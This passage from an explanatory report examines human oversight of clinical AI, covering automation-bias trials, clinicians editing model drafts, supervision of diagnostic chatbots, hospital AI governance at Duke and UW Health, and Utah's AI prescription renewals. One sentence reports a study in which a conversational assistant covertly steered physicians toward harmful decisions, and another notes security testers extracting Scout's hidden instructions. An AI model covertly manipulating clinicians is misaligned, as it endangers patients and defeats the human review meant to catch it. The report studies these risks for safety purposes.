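| Reviewer reads all 1,000 in half the time | 1 minute | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| Safeguards escalate 60 | 10 minutes | 15 | 80% | 8 |
| Safeguards escalate 300 | 2 minutes | 18 | 50% | 11 |

Reading all 1,000 at two minutes each takes 33 hours, so a manager has a reason to halve the time. The last two rows show what can happen when alerts multiply. More sensitive safeguards miss only two errors instead of five, but the reviewer still has ten hours, and only one escalated case in 17 contains an error, compared with one in four before. If the reviewer's catch rate falls as far as the table assumes, more errors reach patients than before.

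Time pressure may make reviewers' errors larger without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with advice from an AI system. In 560 judgements, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer 38 times, and right advice corrected them 29 times. Harmful changes made up about 7% of judgements with or without time pressure, but experts in a hurry ended up further from the correct value. The 7% understates how often wrong advice misled the experts, because the 560 judgements include those for which the advice was right.

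The formula also leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. If the reviewer who stops 12 errors also wrongly changes 1% of the 980 correct recommendations, that adds about 10 new errors, and the total falls only from 20 to 18. If the reviewer wrongly changes more than about 1.2% of them, the clinic would have fewer wrong orders without review. Many of these changes would only cause harmless delays, but a clinic that counts only the errors its reviewers catch won't notice the harmful ones.

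### What does a reviewer need?

A reviewer needs information that didn't come from the model, so the app's summary of a record isn't enough. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, so showing the original laboratory results beside the order would probably help more than a reminder to look them up.

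The reviewer also has to know enough to recognise the mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

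*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a stronger effect of training among 20 radiology residents who assessed written breast-imaging cases. The more senior residents had about one-tenth the odds of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. The size of that effect is very uncertain because the study included so few residents.

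Reviewers' authority to override the system also matters, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The physicians in the experiments below could disagree with the model without consequences for themselves. Clinicians may reject the model's advice less often than those physicians did if doing so keeps patients waiting or annoys a manager.

The last requirement, that errors be frequent enough to hold the reviewer's attention, is the hardest to meet. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who studied automated systems in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed both automation bias and complacency to how people divide limited attention. A busy person checks whatever seems most likely to be wrong, which is rarely a system that is right 98% of the time. Improving the model may therefore make its reviewer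 less vigilant.

### Physicians given wrong advice

Randomised trials have now tested automation bias in physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one from Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

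Physicians offered unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That figure averages all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered ones, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted it.

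The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also summarises a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below baseline.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave each of 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

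CORA clearly helped the physicians, but they seem to have been much less effective as a check on it. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), which is better than the physicians did with its help. In the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the physicians ended with the right answer only 31 times. In another 67, they ended with a wrong answer although CORA's was right. These were exam-style questions with no patient to examine or record to open, so the physicians had little information that CORA lacked.

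Citations that seemed to support a wrong answer made it harder for physicians to reject. When CORA contradicted a physician's correct answer and none of its sources seemed to support the contradiction, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support CORA, the physician kept it in only 8 of 23. The physicians themselves judged whether the sources gave support, and someone already persuaded by an answer may judge its sources more favorably, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

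These errors were all accidental or planted for measurement, but an assistant could also mislead on purpose. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026), an October preprint, 225 physicians rarely detected that an assistant was steering them towards harmful decisions.

### Editing messages that the model has drafted

Answering patients' messages takes clinicians a lot of time, and many hospitals now have a model write the first draft. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*, asked six oncologists to answer messages from invented cancer patients, first alone and later by editing drafts from GPT-4. The oncologists judged that 12 of 156 drafts (7.7%) could cause severe harm or death if sent unedited. They made larger changes to the more harmful drafts.

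The oncologists' edited replies nevertheless stayed close to the drafts. The drafts averaged 169 words and the edited replies 160, while replies the oncologists wrote alone averaged 34. The researchers found no significant difference in overall content between the drafts and the edited replies. When the oncologists wrote alone, they more often told the patient to come in or said what they would do next. An edited reply can therefore be free of false statements but omit the most important instruction.

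Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, found similar habits among nine eye surgeons in India who answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. The surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly. They caught some plain errors, such as a statement that the operation involves no needle in the eye. But one surgeon left in advice to wait one week before washing the hair because the draft was "not completely wrong", although he would have said two weeks.

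The drafts still seem to have made the answers safer. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been written, rated as harmful 14 of the answers that colleagues wrote from scratch and 7 of those that started from a draft. Starting from a draft was also faster, at 28 seconds per answer compared with 52. Most of the time saved came from drafts that the surgeons left unchanged, since the ones they edited took 50 seconds.

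Clinicians are less accepting of drafts in real use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that they adopted few drafts in live pilots and nearly always had to edit them. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add to the editing work.

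Clinicians also seem to choose well among the drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) applied an automated checker to 1,570 drafts, of which clinicians had used 132. The checker found 0.27 errors per draft among those they used and 0.69 among those they discarded. Clinicians were good at avoiding drafts with the wrong patient's name or an unanswered question, but failures to escalate care were 1.1 percentage points more common in the drafts they used. That fits the pattern of overlooked omissions, though one or two drafts would be enough to produce the difference.

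### Supervising a diagnostic chatbot

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a Google DeepMind system that interviews patients by text but isn't allowed to give them a diagnosis or treatment advice. The system writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician later reads both with the full transcript, can edit them, and then sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

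Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. They also consulted early-career physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who all worked under the same restrictions. The supervising physicians didn't know whether a person or the AI had interviewed the patient.

The supervising physicians sent the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of the scenarios. Their edits improved the quality of its diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios (6.7%) and made it worse in 13 (21.7%). Independent physicians rated the AI's cases above those of both human groups, but approved of the supervisor's decision in only half of them. They usually complained that the supervisor hadn't edited the note appropriately. Supervision took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation did in an earlier study.

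These results resemble those for CORA. When the system outperforms many of its potential reviewers, a typical edit is as likely to do harm as good. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't reproduce existing clinical practice and probably underestimates clinicians, who rarely diagnose by text.

A later version of the system talked to real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had a physician watch each of 100 conversations live at a clinic in Boston. The physician had to stop the conversation if it might cause clinical harm, or if the patient was in danger, was badly distressed by the conversation or asked to end it. Afterwards, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

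None of the 100 conversations had to be stopped, which is compatible with a true stopping rate of up to about 3%. The result also doesn't show how reliably the supervisors would have noticed a dangerous error, because the researchers planted none. The clinic had already excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental-health complaints. Live supervision is a sensible way to begin, but it occupies one physician for every conversation, so it saves no staff time.

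When an agent continues working after a correction, the wording of the correction affects whether the error gets resolved. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) compared two responses to the first error a clinical AI made in a case. On one set of labels, a structured correction resolved the error by the next checkpoint in 86.2% of 236 hospital cases, whereas a bare rejection did so in 26.6%. In another set of results, from three collections of cases, the rates were 67% to 79% for structured corrections and 16% to 32% for bare rejections. The AI resolved 24% of errors with no intervention, so a bare rejection may achieve almost nothing.

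New, unrelated problems that might be unsafe appeared within two checkpoints after 45.1% of structured corrections, compared with 28.3% of bare rejections. A reviewer who has explained a mistake therefore needs to read the whole revised plan, including the parts that were right before.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

A common proposal is for clinicians to decide before they see the model's advice. All the physicians in the CORA study did this, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. They might have given up more if they had seen CORA's answer first, but the study had no such group. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Diagnostic performance was better in both cases than with conventional resources, but this result doesn't show that deciding first protects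 clinicians from wrong advice. Deciding first also uses up much of the time that the model was supposed to save.

The evidence for displaying uncertainty is better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

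The score and colour came from the average of three language models from different families. This is more promising than asking a model how confident it is, since the triage chatbots discussed earlier were highly confident about every emergency they underestimated. But other models may find a planted error easier to spot than one they would make themselves. If all three models share a mistake, as Yang's judges often did, a green light could mislead a reviewer as a convincing citation can. The physicians also saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which helped.

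*AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations didn't remove the effect.

A clinic could also plant errors in the queue, much as airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. This would make errors more frequent and let the clinic measure the reviewers' catch rate. The trials with ChatGPT used planted errors only to measure performance, so they give no evidence that planting keeps people attentive. Measuring the catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With 100, the range narrows to about 10 points either side of the estimate. The clinic would also have to make sure that a planted order can never reach a pharmacy, even if the reviewer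 approves it.

A second reader, like a second judge, adds less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 16%, or about 3 of the 20 in the example. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, both miss about 26%, or 5 of the 20. Working from the same draft probably increases the overlap. Chen and colleagues found that two oncologists' agreement on what to include in a reply, corrected for chance, was 0.10 out of 1 when they wrote alone and 0.52 when they edited the same draft. This consistency may be good for patients, but it makes the second reader less useful as a check. A second reader who starts from the patient's record, without seeing the draft or the first reader's verdict, should be more independent.

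The 44 physicians in Pakistan had just taken a course on the limits of language models, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. Because all of them had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. A course certificate doesn't show that a clinic's reviewers catch errors.

### Will reviewers lose the skill they need?

Clinicians review the system's output using skills they acquired by doing the work themselves. A doctor who mostly approves drafted prescriptions may write very few from scratch, and those skills could weaken. The danger is greater for trainees, who may never develop the judgement that senior reviewers rely on. The experienced radiologists who best resisted wrong suggestions had presumably learned to read mammograms without suggestions.

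*Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who use a model to get answers may practise less at generating possible diagnoses and revising them as new information arrives. The warning rests largely on viewpoint and survey-based papers, and the paper also cites experimental evidence that structured help from a model can improve diagnosis in the short term. Neither the warning nor the experimental evidence shows how well a trainee will work alone after five years with the model. Some of the Indian eye surgeons thought the drafts were already affecting them, and one told Sharma and colleagues, "It changes our mindset."

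A hospital could measure the effect by having clinicians handle some cases without the model each month and comparing their results over time. These sessions would also give them practice for times when the system is down.

### When human review does help

Human review can remove most of the errors in a draft. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors were easier to catch because they were common and someone who had been in the room could often recognise them. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that one of 50 draft discharge notes described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the false statement, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

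Reviewers can sometimes catch errors even when they are rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI system. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%, close to the rate in the worked example. Pathologists lost accuracy by adopting the system's error in only 12 of those 120. Some of the other 108 diagnoses may have been wrong anyway, so the trial doesn't establish a 90% catch rate. The pathologists could examine the tissue themselves, so they had independent evidence that the physicians in the CORA study lacked.

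Physicians may also copy less in practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from the specialists' notes who had received the chatbot's report, and did little better than chance. The specialists evidently didn't adopt its assessments wholesale, though the result would look the same if they had ignored the report.

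Reviewers still struggle most with omissions. *For the record* notes that these are particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. The clinician approving a methotrexate order may easily notice "once daily" but miss the lack of a recent kidney test. A rule can check whether the test exists and display the result, so that the clinician only has to judge what it means.

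## What does ethical oversight decide, and who carries it out?

Ethical oversight decides, for example, whether every methotrexate order needs a clinician's approval and whether the resulting delays are acceptable. Tests can estimate how many dangerous orders reach patients with and without the approval step, but they can't determine how many are too many.

*Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* lists the six principles in the World Health Organization's (WHO) 2021 guidance on AI in health: human autonomy, well-being and safety, transparency and explainability, responsibility and accountability, inclusiveness and equity, and responsiveness and sustainability. They are difficult to apply because they conflict, though few people would object to any one of them. Scanning patients' messages for signs of suicide risk may save lives, but it also intrudes on their privacy, which WHO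 counts as part of autonomy.

### Decisions that tests leave open

An oversight body has to decide whether a use is justified. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, which discusses AI in judgements that further treatment is pointless, argues that risks such as bias and inaccuracy aren't enough to rule a use out. Those risks should be compared with the risks of existing practice. A prescription-renewal app that makes some mistakes may still be better than a three-week wait. Accuracy alone doesn't justify a use either, and *High-reward, high-risk technologies* asks whether scientific validity should be the only criterion. The app could get every order right and still take away an isolated patient's only regular conversation with a nurse.

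According to *The ethics of advancing artificial intelligence in healthcare*, under WHO's guidance, people should understand the role that AI systems play in their care. A patient who is told only that "this service uses AI" could still wrongly assume that a doctor chose the dose.

Deciding how long to keep the app's logs involves a trade-off between patient safety and privacy. If the clinic deletes them after 30 days, it can't trace the patients affected by a defect it discovers in the third month, but if it keeps them for years, a thief could steal years of medical messages.

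The oversight body should also decide before launch what would make it stop the system, because people who have invested in a system can usually find a reason to continue. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* suggests criteria including unacceptable differences between patient groups, more false positives and clinically important missed cases. Someone still has to set a numerical threshold for "unacceptable". Stopping the system can also harm patients who have come to depend on it.

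The remaining decisions are which errors are worse and who bears them. These are often hidden inside a technical setting.

### Setting the threshold for a crisis alert

Suppose a health app has 10,000 users, 100 of whom are at serious risk of suicide. The app gives each user a risk score and shows a helpline message to everyone above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reaches more of the 100 but also interrupts more users who are not at serious risk.

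The committee has to decide how many unnecessary interruptions are as bad as one missed person at risk. If that number is w, the total harm, measured in interruptions, is

harm = w × people missed + people interrupted unnecessarily

| Threshold | At-risk users caught | At-risk users missed | Others interrupted | Harm if w = 10 | Harm if w = 50 | Harm if w = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 50 | 100 | 600 | 2,600 | 10,100 |
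| Medium | 75 | 25 | 600 | 850 | 1,850 | 5,600 |
| Low | 90 | 10 | 2,400 | 2,500 | 2,900 | 4,400 |

The high threshold does the least harm if w is 10, the medium one if w is 50, and the low one if w is 200. Testers can supply the numbers of people caught, missed and interrupted, but not the value of w.

The committee doesn't have to agree on an exact value of w. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one catches 25 more people and interrupts 500 more, which is 20 interruptions for each extra person caught. Moving from medium to low adds 120 interruptions for each extra person caught. Members who think w is 30 and members who think it is 100 should therefore both choose the medium threshold.

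Comparing a death with a moment's annoyance would be the wrong way to set w, because most people the alert misses will not die and some of those it catches will ignore it. Frequent false alerts may also teach users to dismiss the message, which would make each interruption more harmful than it looks.

If the score is an accurate probability p, showing the alert avoids an expected harm of p × w and causes an expected harm of 1 − p. The app should show it when the first is larger, which happens when

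p > 1 / (1 + w)

With w at 50, the threshold is about 2%, but this only works if the scores are accurate. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* examined two models that identify patients with whom clinicians should discuss end-of-life wishes. The researchers asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a set period, and used the answers in place of actual deaths. In hospital medicine, the outcome was 2.5 times as common as a model from Epic, a medical-records company, had predicted. If the crisis score understated risk by the same factor, a score of 2% would mean an actual risk of about 5%. The app would behave as if the committee had set w at about 19, which is just low enough to favour the high threshold in the table.

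The audit also gives an example of this kind of choice. Among hospital cancer patients, Epic's model flagged 21% overall and caught 27% of those it should have flagged. Stanford's own model flagged 75% and caught 89%. Clinicians agreed with at least about three-quarters of either model's flags, so false alarms weren't the main problem. The hospital had to consider whether its staff could have that conversation with three-quarters of these patients.

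An overall catch rate doesn't show which groups the errors affect most. Suppose the medium threshold catches 65 of the 80 at-risk users who write in English but only 10 of the 20 who write in Spanish. The committee could lower the threshold for Spanish messages, but that would interrupt more Spanish speakers who are safe. It could also delay the launch until the model improves, but that would leave everyone without an alert until then. The Stanford audit found no differences by sex, but both models missed more of the Hispanic or Latino men whose race the hospital had recorded as "Other". Separate checks by sex and by ethnicity might not have revealed this.

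### Who makes these decisions?

Research ethics committees, called institutional review boards in the United States, can refuse permission for research on people. Fareed and colleagues found that many studies of language models in healthcare had received approval or an exemption, and typically obtained consent and removed identifying details. But many researchers did little beyond these standard protections to address risks specific to AI. These committees review research, so a hospital that adopts a tool for routine care may never need their permission.

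Hospitals have therefore set up separate committees for AI in routine care. In the United States, the main guidance for them comes from the Joint Commission, which sets standards for healthcare organisations, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians. Joint Commission (2025) announced the partnership with CHAI in June 2025, and the guidance followed in September. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists the guidance's seven elements: governance structures, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety problems, staff training and bias assessment. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) says that, to assess bias, hospitals should ask vendors for their data, test the system on local patients and repeat the audit regularly.

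A hospital that followed this advice would probably discover the gap between English and Spanish speakers, but the guidance leaves the hospital to decide how to respond. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues describe the guidance as voluntary and non-binding in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, and CHAI says organisations can interpret it flexibly. The Joint Commission has since launched a certification for hospitals that can demonstrate governance, safeguards and monitoring, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. It certifies the hospital's arrangements, so a certified hospital could still be using a poor app.

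Professional bodies mostly set expectations. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the American surgeons' society SAGES, says hospitals should vet new models, monitor them continuously and phase out those that perform poorly. It compares monitoring AI at the bedside to the work of hospital pharmacists, who check that doctors use drugs appropriately. Licensing boards have power over clinicians but usually little over software, although Utah's board complained about the state's prescription-renewal service. AI developers also appoint advisory councils, whose influence depends on the company.

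### From trial to system-wide use at Duke

Duke Health in North Carolina requires staff to register any algorithm that may affect patient care, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. An oversight committee then reviews the algorithm at checkpoints between development and routine use. In one phase, called "silent evaluation", the algorithm runs on current patients without affecting their care. Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft form, suggests evidence applicants can submit, including the likely effects of false positives, false negatives and hallucinations, a plan for monitoring fairness, and criteria for updating or retiring the tool. Applicants should also report later changes, such as a new threshold. The committee was overseeing 52 algorithms when a 2022 article described its work.

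*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) follows a tool called Scout through this system. Scout answers a clinician's question about one patient's record and links each claim to its source. It doesn't diagnose or recommend treatment.

Scout began as research in September 2025, with a randomised trial and a limited launch under a protocol that Duke's research ethics committee oversaw. Participating clinicians gave written consent. From January 2026, Duke's security office tested whether Scout could leak records or produce harmful content. The testers couldn't extract one patient's data while using another's record, but they did get Scout to reveal more of its instructions than its developers intended, and they found that its audit logs needed independent verification. The developers fixed these problems, and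 the security office approved Scout on 3 April. The compliance office and the oversight committee confirmed the approval on 27 April, about seven months after clinicians had started using Scout on real records. On 9 July, Duke opened it to 8,306 accounts, on condition that users completed a course of about 11 minutes.

In April, clinicians testing a discharge summary noticed that Scout sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, so only people who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the error. The developers instructed Scout to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose. In May, after the committee's confirmation, the developers found that Scout could in rare cases give an answer with no supporting evidence. They made the evidence check the last step before the answer and added two tests that run before every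 release.

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures performance at a single point in time, from governance, which continues to manage the system afterwards. The May defect illustrates why oversight has to continue after approval.

Duke also regulates the instructions that clinicians save for reuse, and requires more evidence as more people use them. A clinician's personal instruction needs no extra evidence, but the clinician must check each result. For up to about five users, a local team tests the instruction on at least five patient cases and requires a success rate above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance. For six to 20 users, Duke requires at least 30 evaluated runs. Use across Duke requires central approval and continuing automated checks.

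This is a sensible way to use limited reviewing time, but the early stages are weak tests. With five cases, a threshold of "more than 85%" requires all five to pass, yet an instruction that fails on one patient in five would still meet it about a third of the time. Even after 30 perfect runs, the true failure rate could be nearly 10%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated these requirements.

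Most use of Scout also falls outside the stages. Saved instructions accounted for 19% of the 80,465 tasks, and only two of the 752 saved instructions had received central approval. For nearly everything else, the safeguard was the clinician reading the answer, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that clinicians may miss errors.

Decisions that look purely financial can have ethical consequences. After senior leaders encouraged lower costs, the Scout team replaced the option to search a patient's whole history with a two-year window. The median cost of a whole-history search was $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day search. Clinicians can still enter earlier dates, but one who accepts the two-year window could miss a note about a severe drug reaction five years ago. An oversight committee should review a change like this because it affects which errors patients face.

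### What have hospital committees refused or withdrawn?

UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, published a fuller account of how it retires its AI systems. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes a process that starts with an intake form, on which the person proposing a system answers basic questions. A central committee then decides whether to appoint a subcommittee for the system. The subcommittee tests the system on UW Health's own patients, including particular demographic groups, and continues to meet after launch. Research projects go to the research ethics committee instead.

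UW Health used a model to predict busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. It worked at first. Then average patient numbers rose and the department increased its regular staffing. Managers no longer had a call-in shift to plan, so UW Health retired the model.

By 2022, UW Health had used the process for ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications. Liao and colleagues define a retirement as the removal of a system that is no longer needed, so neither retirement shows that the committee could stop a system that was hurting patients. The decision not to deploy is better evidence of an effective check, because UW Health rejected the model for poor performance before anyone used it in care. But that is only one decision, and the process mostly covered prediction models rather than language models.

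The committee can also review only the systems it knows about. Liao and colleagues admit that the committee may overlook AI inside a larger product that the vendor doesn't market as an algorithm. A language model that drafts replies inside medical-records software could easily be missed this way.

At Duke, reviewers clearly changed Scout, but Yeh and colleagues say its effects on safety have not been established. The Stanford audit found a difference between patient groups, which is a necessary step towards reducing it. None of this shows whether patients are safer in hospitals with such committees.

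### Can these bodies do the job?

Critics often say that ethics bodies give advice nobody has to follow. OpenAI's council on well-being and AI is an example. In January 2026, its members unanimously opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would get access. At one point, OpenAI's age-prediction system was misclassifying about 12% of minors as adults, which could have let in millions of them. The company told the council it would go ahead anyway. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* adds that OpenAI had introduced the council only hours before its chief executive announced the feature.

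In March, OpenAI delayed the launch, saying it was prioritising other products. People familiar with the matter also mentioned internal concerns and technical problems. The council may therefore have had some influence, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

OpenAI could fairly argue against giving the council a veto over every feature, because the company is responsible for its products and a handful of psychologists shouldn't decide what adults may read. Some of its staff compared a ban on erotica to past bans on discussing gay and transgender people. These arguments don't justify overruling the council in private. A company could commit to publishing its advisers' objections, and its answers to them, before launch. When an error can kill, as with a prescription app, the oversight body should have the power to block the launch.

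Independence is also a problem when the people who build a system help to oversee it. The Duke institute that developed Scout also runs it, manages its evaluation and governance, and wrote the study of its adoption. This has advantages, because the builders know where the system is likely to fail, and they found the evidence defect themselves. Duke's security office and oversight committee provided separate reviews. A better arrangement would let the builders collect the evidence but have someone outside the team choose the test cases and set the pass mark.

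Ethicists and doctors may also lack the technical knowledge to question a developer. A philosopher, for example, is unlikely to ask when Scout's evidence check runs. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend people with technical experience for key roles, according to Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance on Provider Use* (2025). *From Agents to Governance* similarly says that clinician leaders should connect the medical staff with technical auditors rather than run the audits themselves. A lack of clinical knowledge is just as serious a problem, since an engineer would probably have missed Scout's dose errors. UW Health's separate subcommittees are a good solution because each can recruit the specialists its system needs.

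The hardest criticism to answer is that ethical principles are too vague to test. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies, Real-World Applicability* scored published frameworks against ten UNESCO principles. Human oversight scored lowest, at 24.4%, and adaptive governance involving many groups scored 33.3%. Detailed review procedures can have the same weakness. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* describes a three-stage Stanford process as leading to a well-informed decision to proceed or stop, but criticises it for having no specific performance test.

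*AEGIS* replaces much of the committee's discretion with limits that people set in advance. Software compares a model's performance with those limits and returns one of four decisions: approve, approve with conditions, send for clinical review, or reject. All four occurred when its developers tried it on models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. This makes decisions consistent and easy to check, but someone still has to choose the limits, and that choice is also a value judgement.

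A committee can express its judgement as a rule that testers can check. For the crisis alert, it could record that it puts w between 20 and 120 and therefore chooses the medium threshold. It could also require the alert to catch at least 60% of at-risk users in each language. The alert in the example catches only half of the at-risk users who write in Spanish, so it couldn't launch in Spanish yet. The committee would then have to explain to Spanish speakers why having no alert is better for them than having one that catches half of those at risk.

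## How do the parts work together in a running service?

An oversight committee may require a crisis alert to catch at least 60% of at-risk users in each language. This requirement protects people only if testers measure the alert in each language, programmers hold back any version that falls short, and someone can withdraw the alert if it gets worse after launch. Utah's prescription-renewal service is a good case for studying these connections because the state has published its contract with the company, its exchanges with critics and some of its own reasoning.

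### What should follow a failure?

Suppose a tester finds that the methotrexate app renews the drug for patients whose kidneys are failing. The clinic's pharmacist confirms that the order is dangerous and chooses a rule that would stop it, such as requiring a satisfactory kidney test in the last three months. A programmer may need a week to write and test the rule, so the pharmacist should be able to take methotrexate off the permitted list in the meantime.

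When a clinician rejects an order that passed every automatic check, a colleague should confirm the rejection, because reviewers sometimes change correct answers to wrong ones. Testers should then turn confirmed failures into new tests. This process misses orders that clinicians wrongly approve, so someone also has to reread a sample of approved orders without seeing the original verdict.

If an order injures a patient, or nearly does, the staff on duty need the authority to pause the app without waiting for a committee. The benefit is easy to calculate:

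wrong orders sent = wrong orders per day × days until the orders stop

Suppose a defect makes the app send two wrong orders a day. If the clinic takes ten days to notice, five to convene its committee and seven to repair the software, the app sends 44. If the pharmacist on duty can stop the app as soon as anyone notices, it sends 20.

A pause needs a fallback, because patients still need their medicine. Clinicians could approve every order themselves, but the clinic may have bought the app because it had too few clinicians to do this. The clinic can sustain a pause in renewals of one drug much more easily than a pause of the whole app.

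The oversight committee sets the limits that everyone else enforces, including the permitted drugs, the highest acceptable miss rate and the events that trigger a pause. If the committee sets them before launch, a pharmacist who pauses the app is applying a rule and doesn't have to defend a personal judgement. The deadlines in this table are suggestions for the invented clinic.

| Event | Who acts | What they do | How fast |
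|---|---|---|---|
| A test fails | Pharmacist, then programmer | Suspend the drug, then add a rule | Suspend the same day; add the rule before the drug returns |
| A clinician overrides the app | Another clinician, then testers | Confirm the error and write new tests | One day if the order was dangerous, otherwise a week |
| A patient is hurt or nearly hurt | Staff on duty | Switch to human approval and tell the committee | Switch within minutes; report within 24 hours |
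| A measurement breaks a limit | Staff on duty, then the committee | Restrict the app, then decide whether to repair or retire it | Restrict at once; decide within days |

### What may Doctronic renew?

Doctronic is a telehealth company with a medical chatbot and a network of doctors who see patients by video. Its AI can renew prescriptions for people in Utah because the state waived the rules that would have prevented it. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The service became public in January 2026. Renewals initially cost $4 each, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

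The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft", the office, the company and the state's licensing division signed the 12-month agreement in October 2025. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

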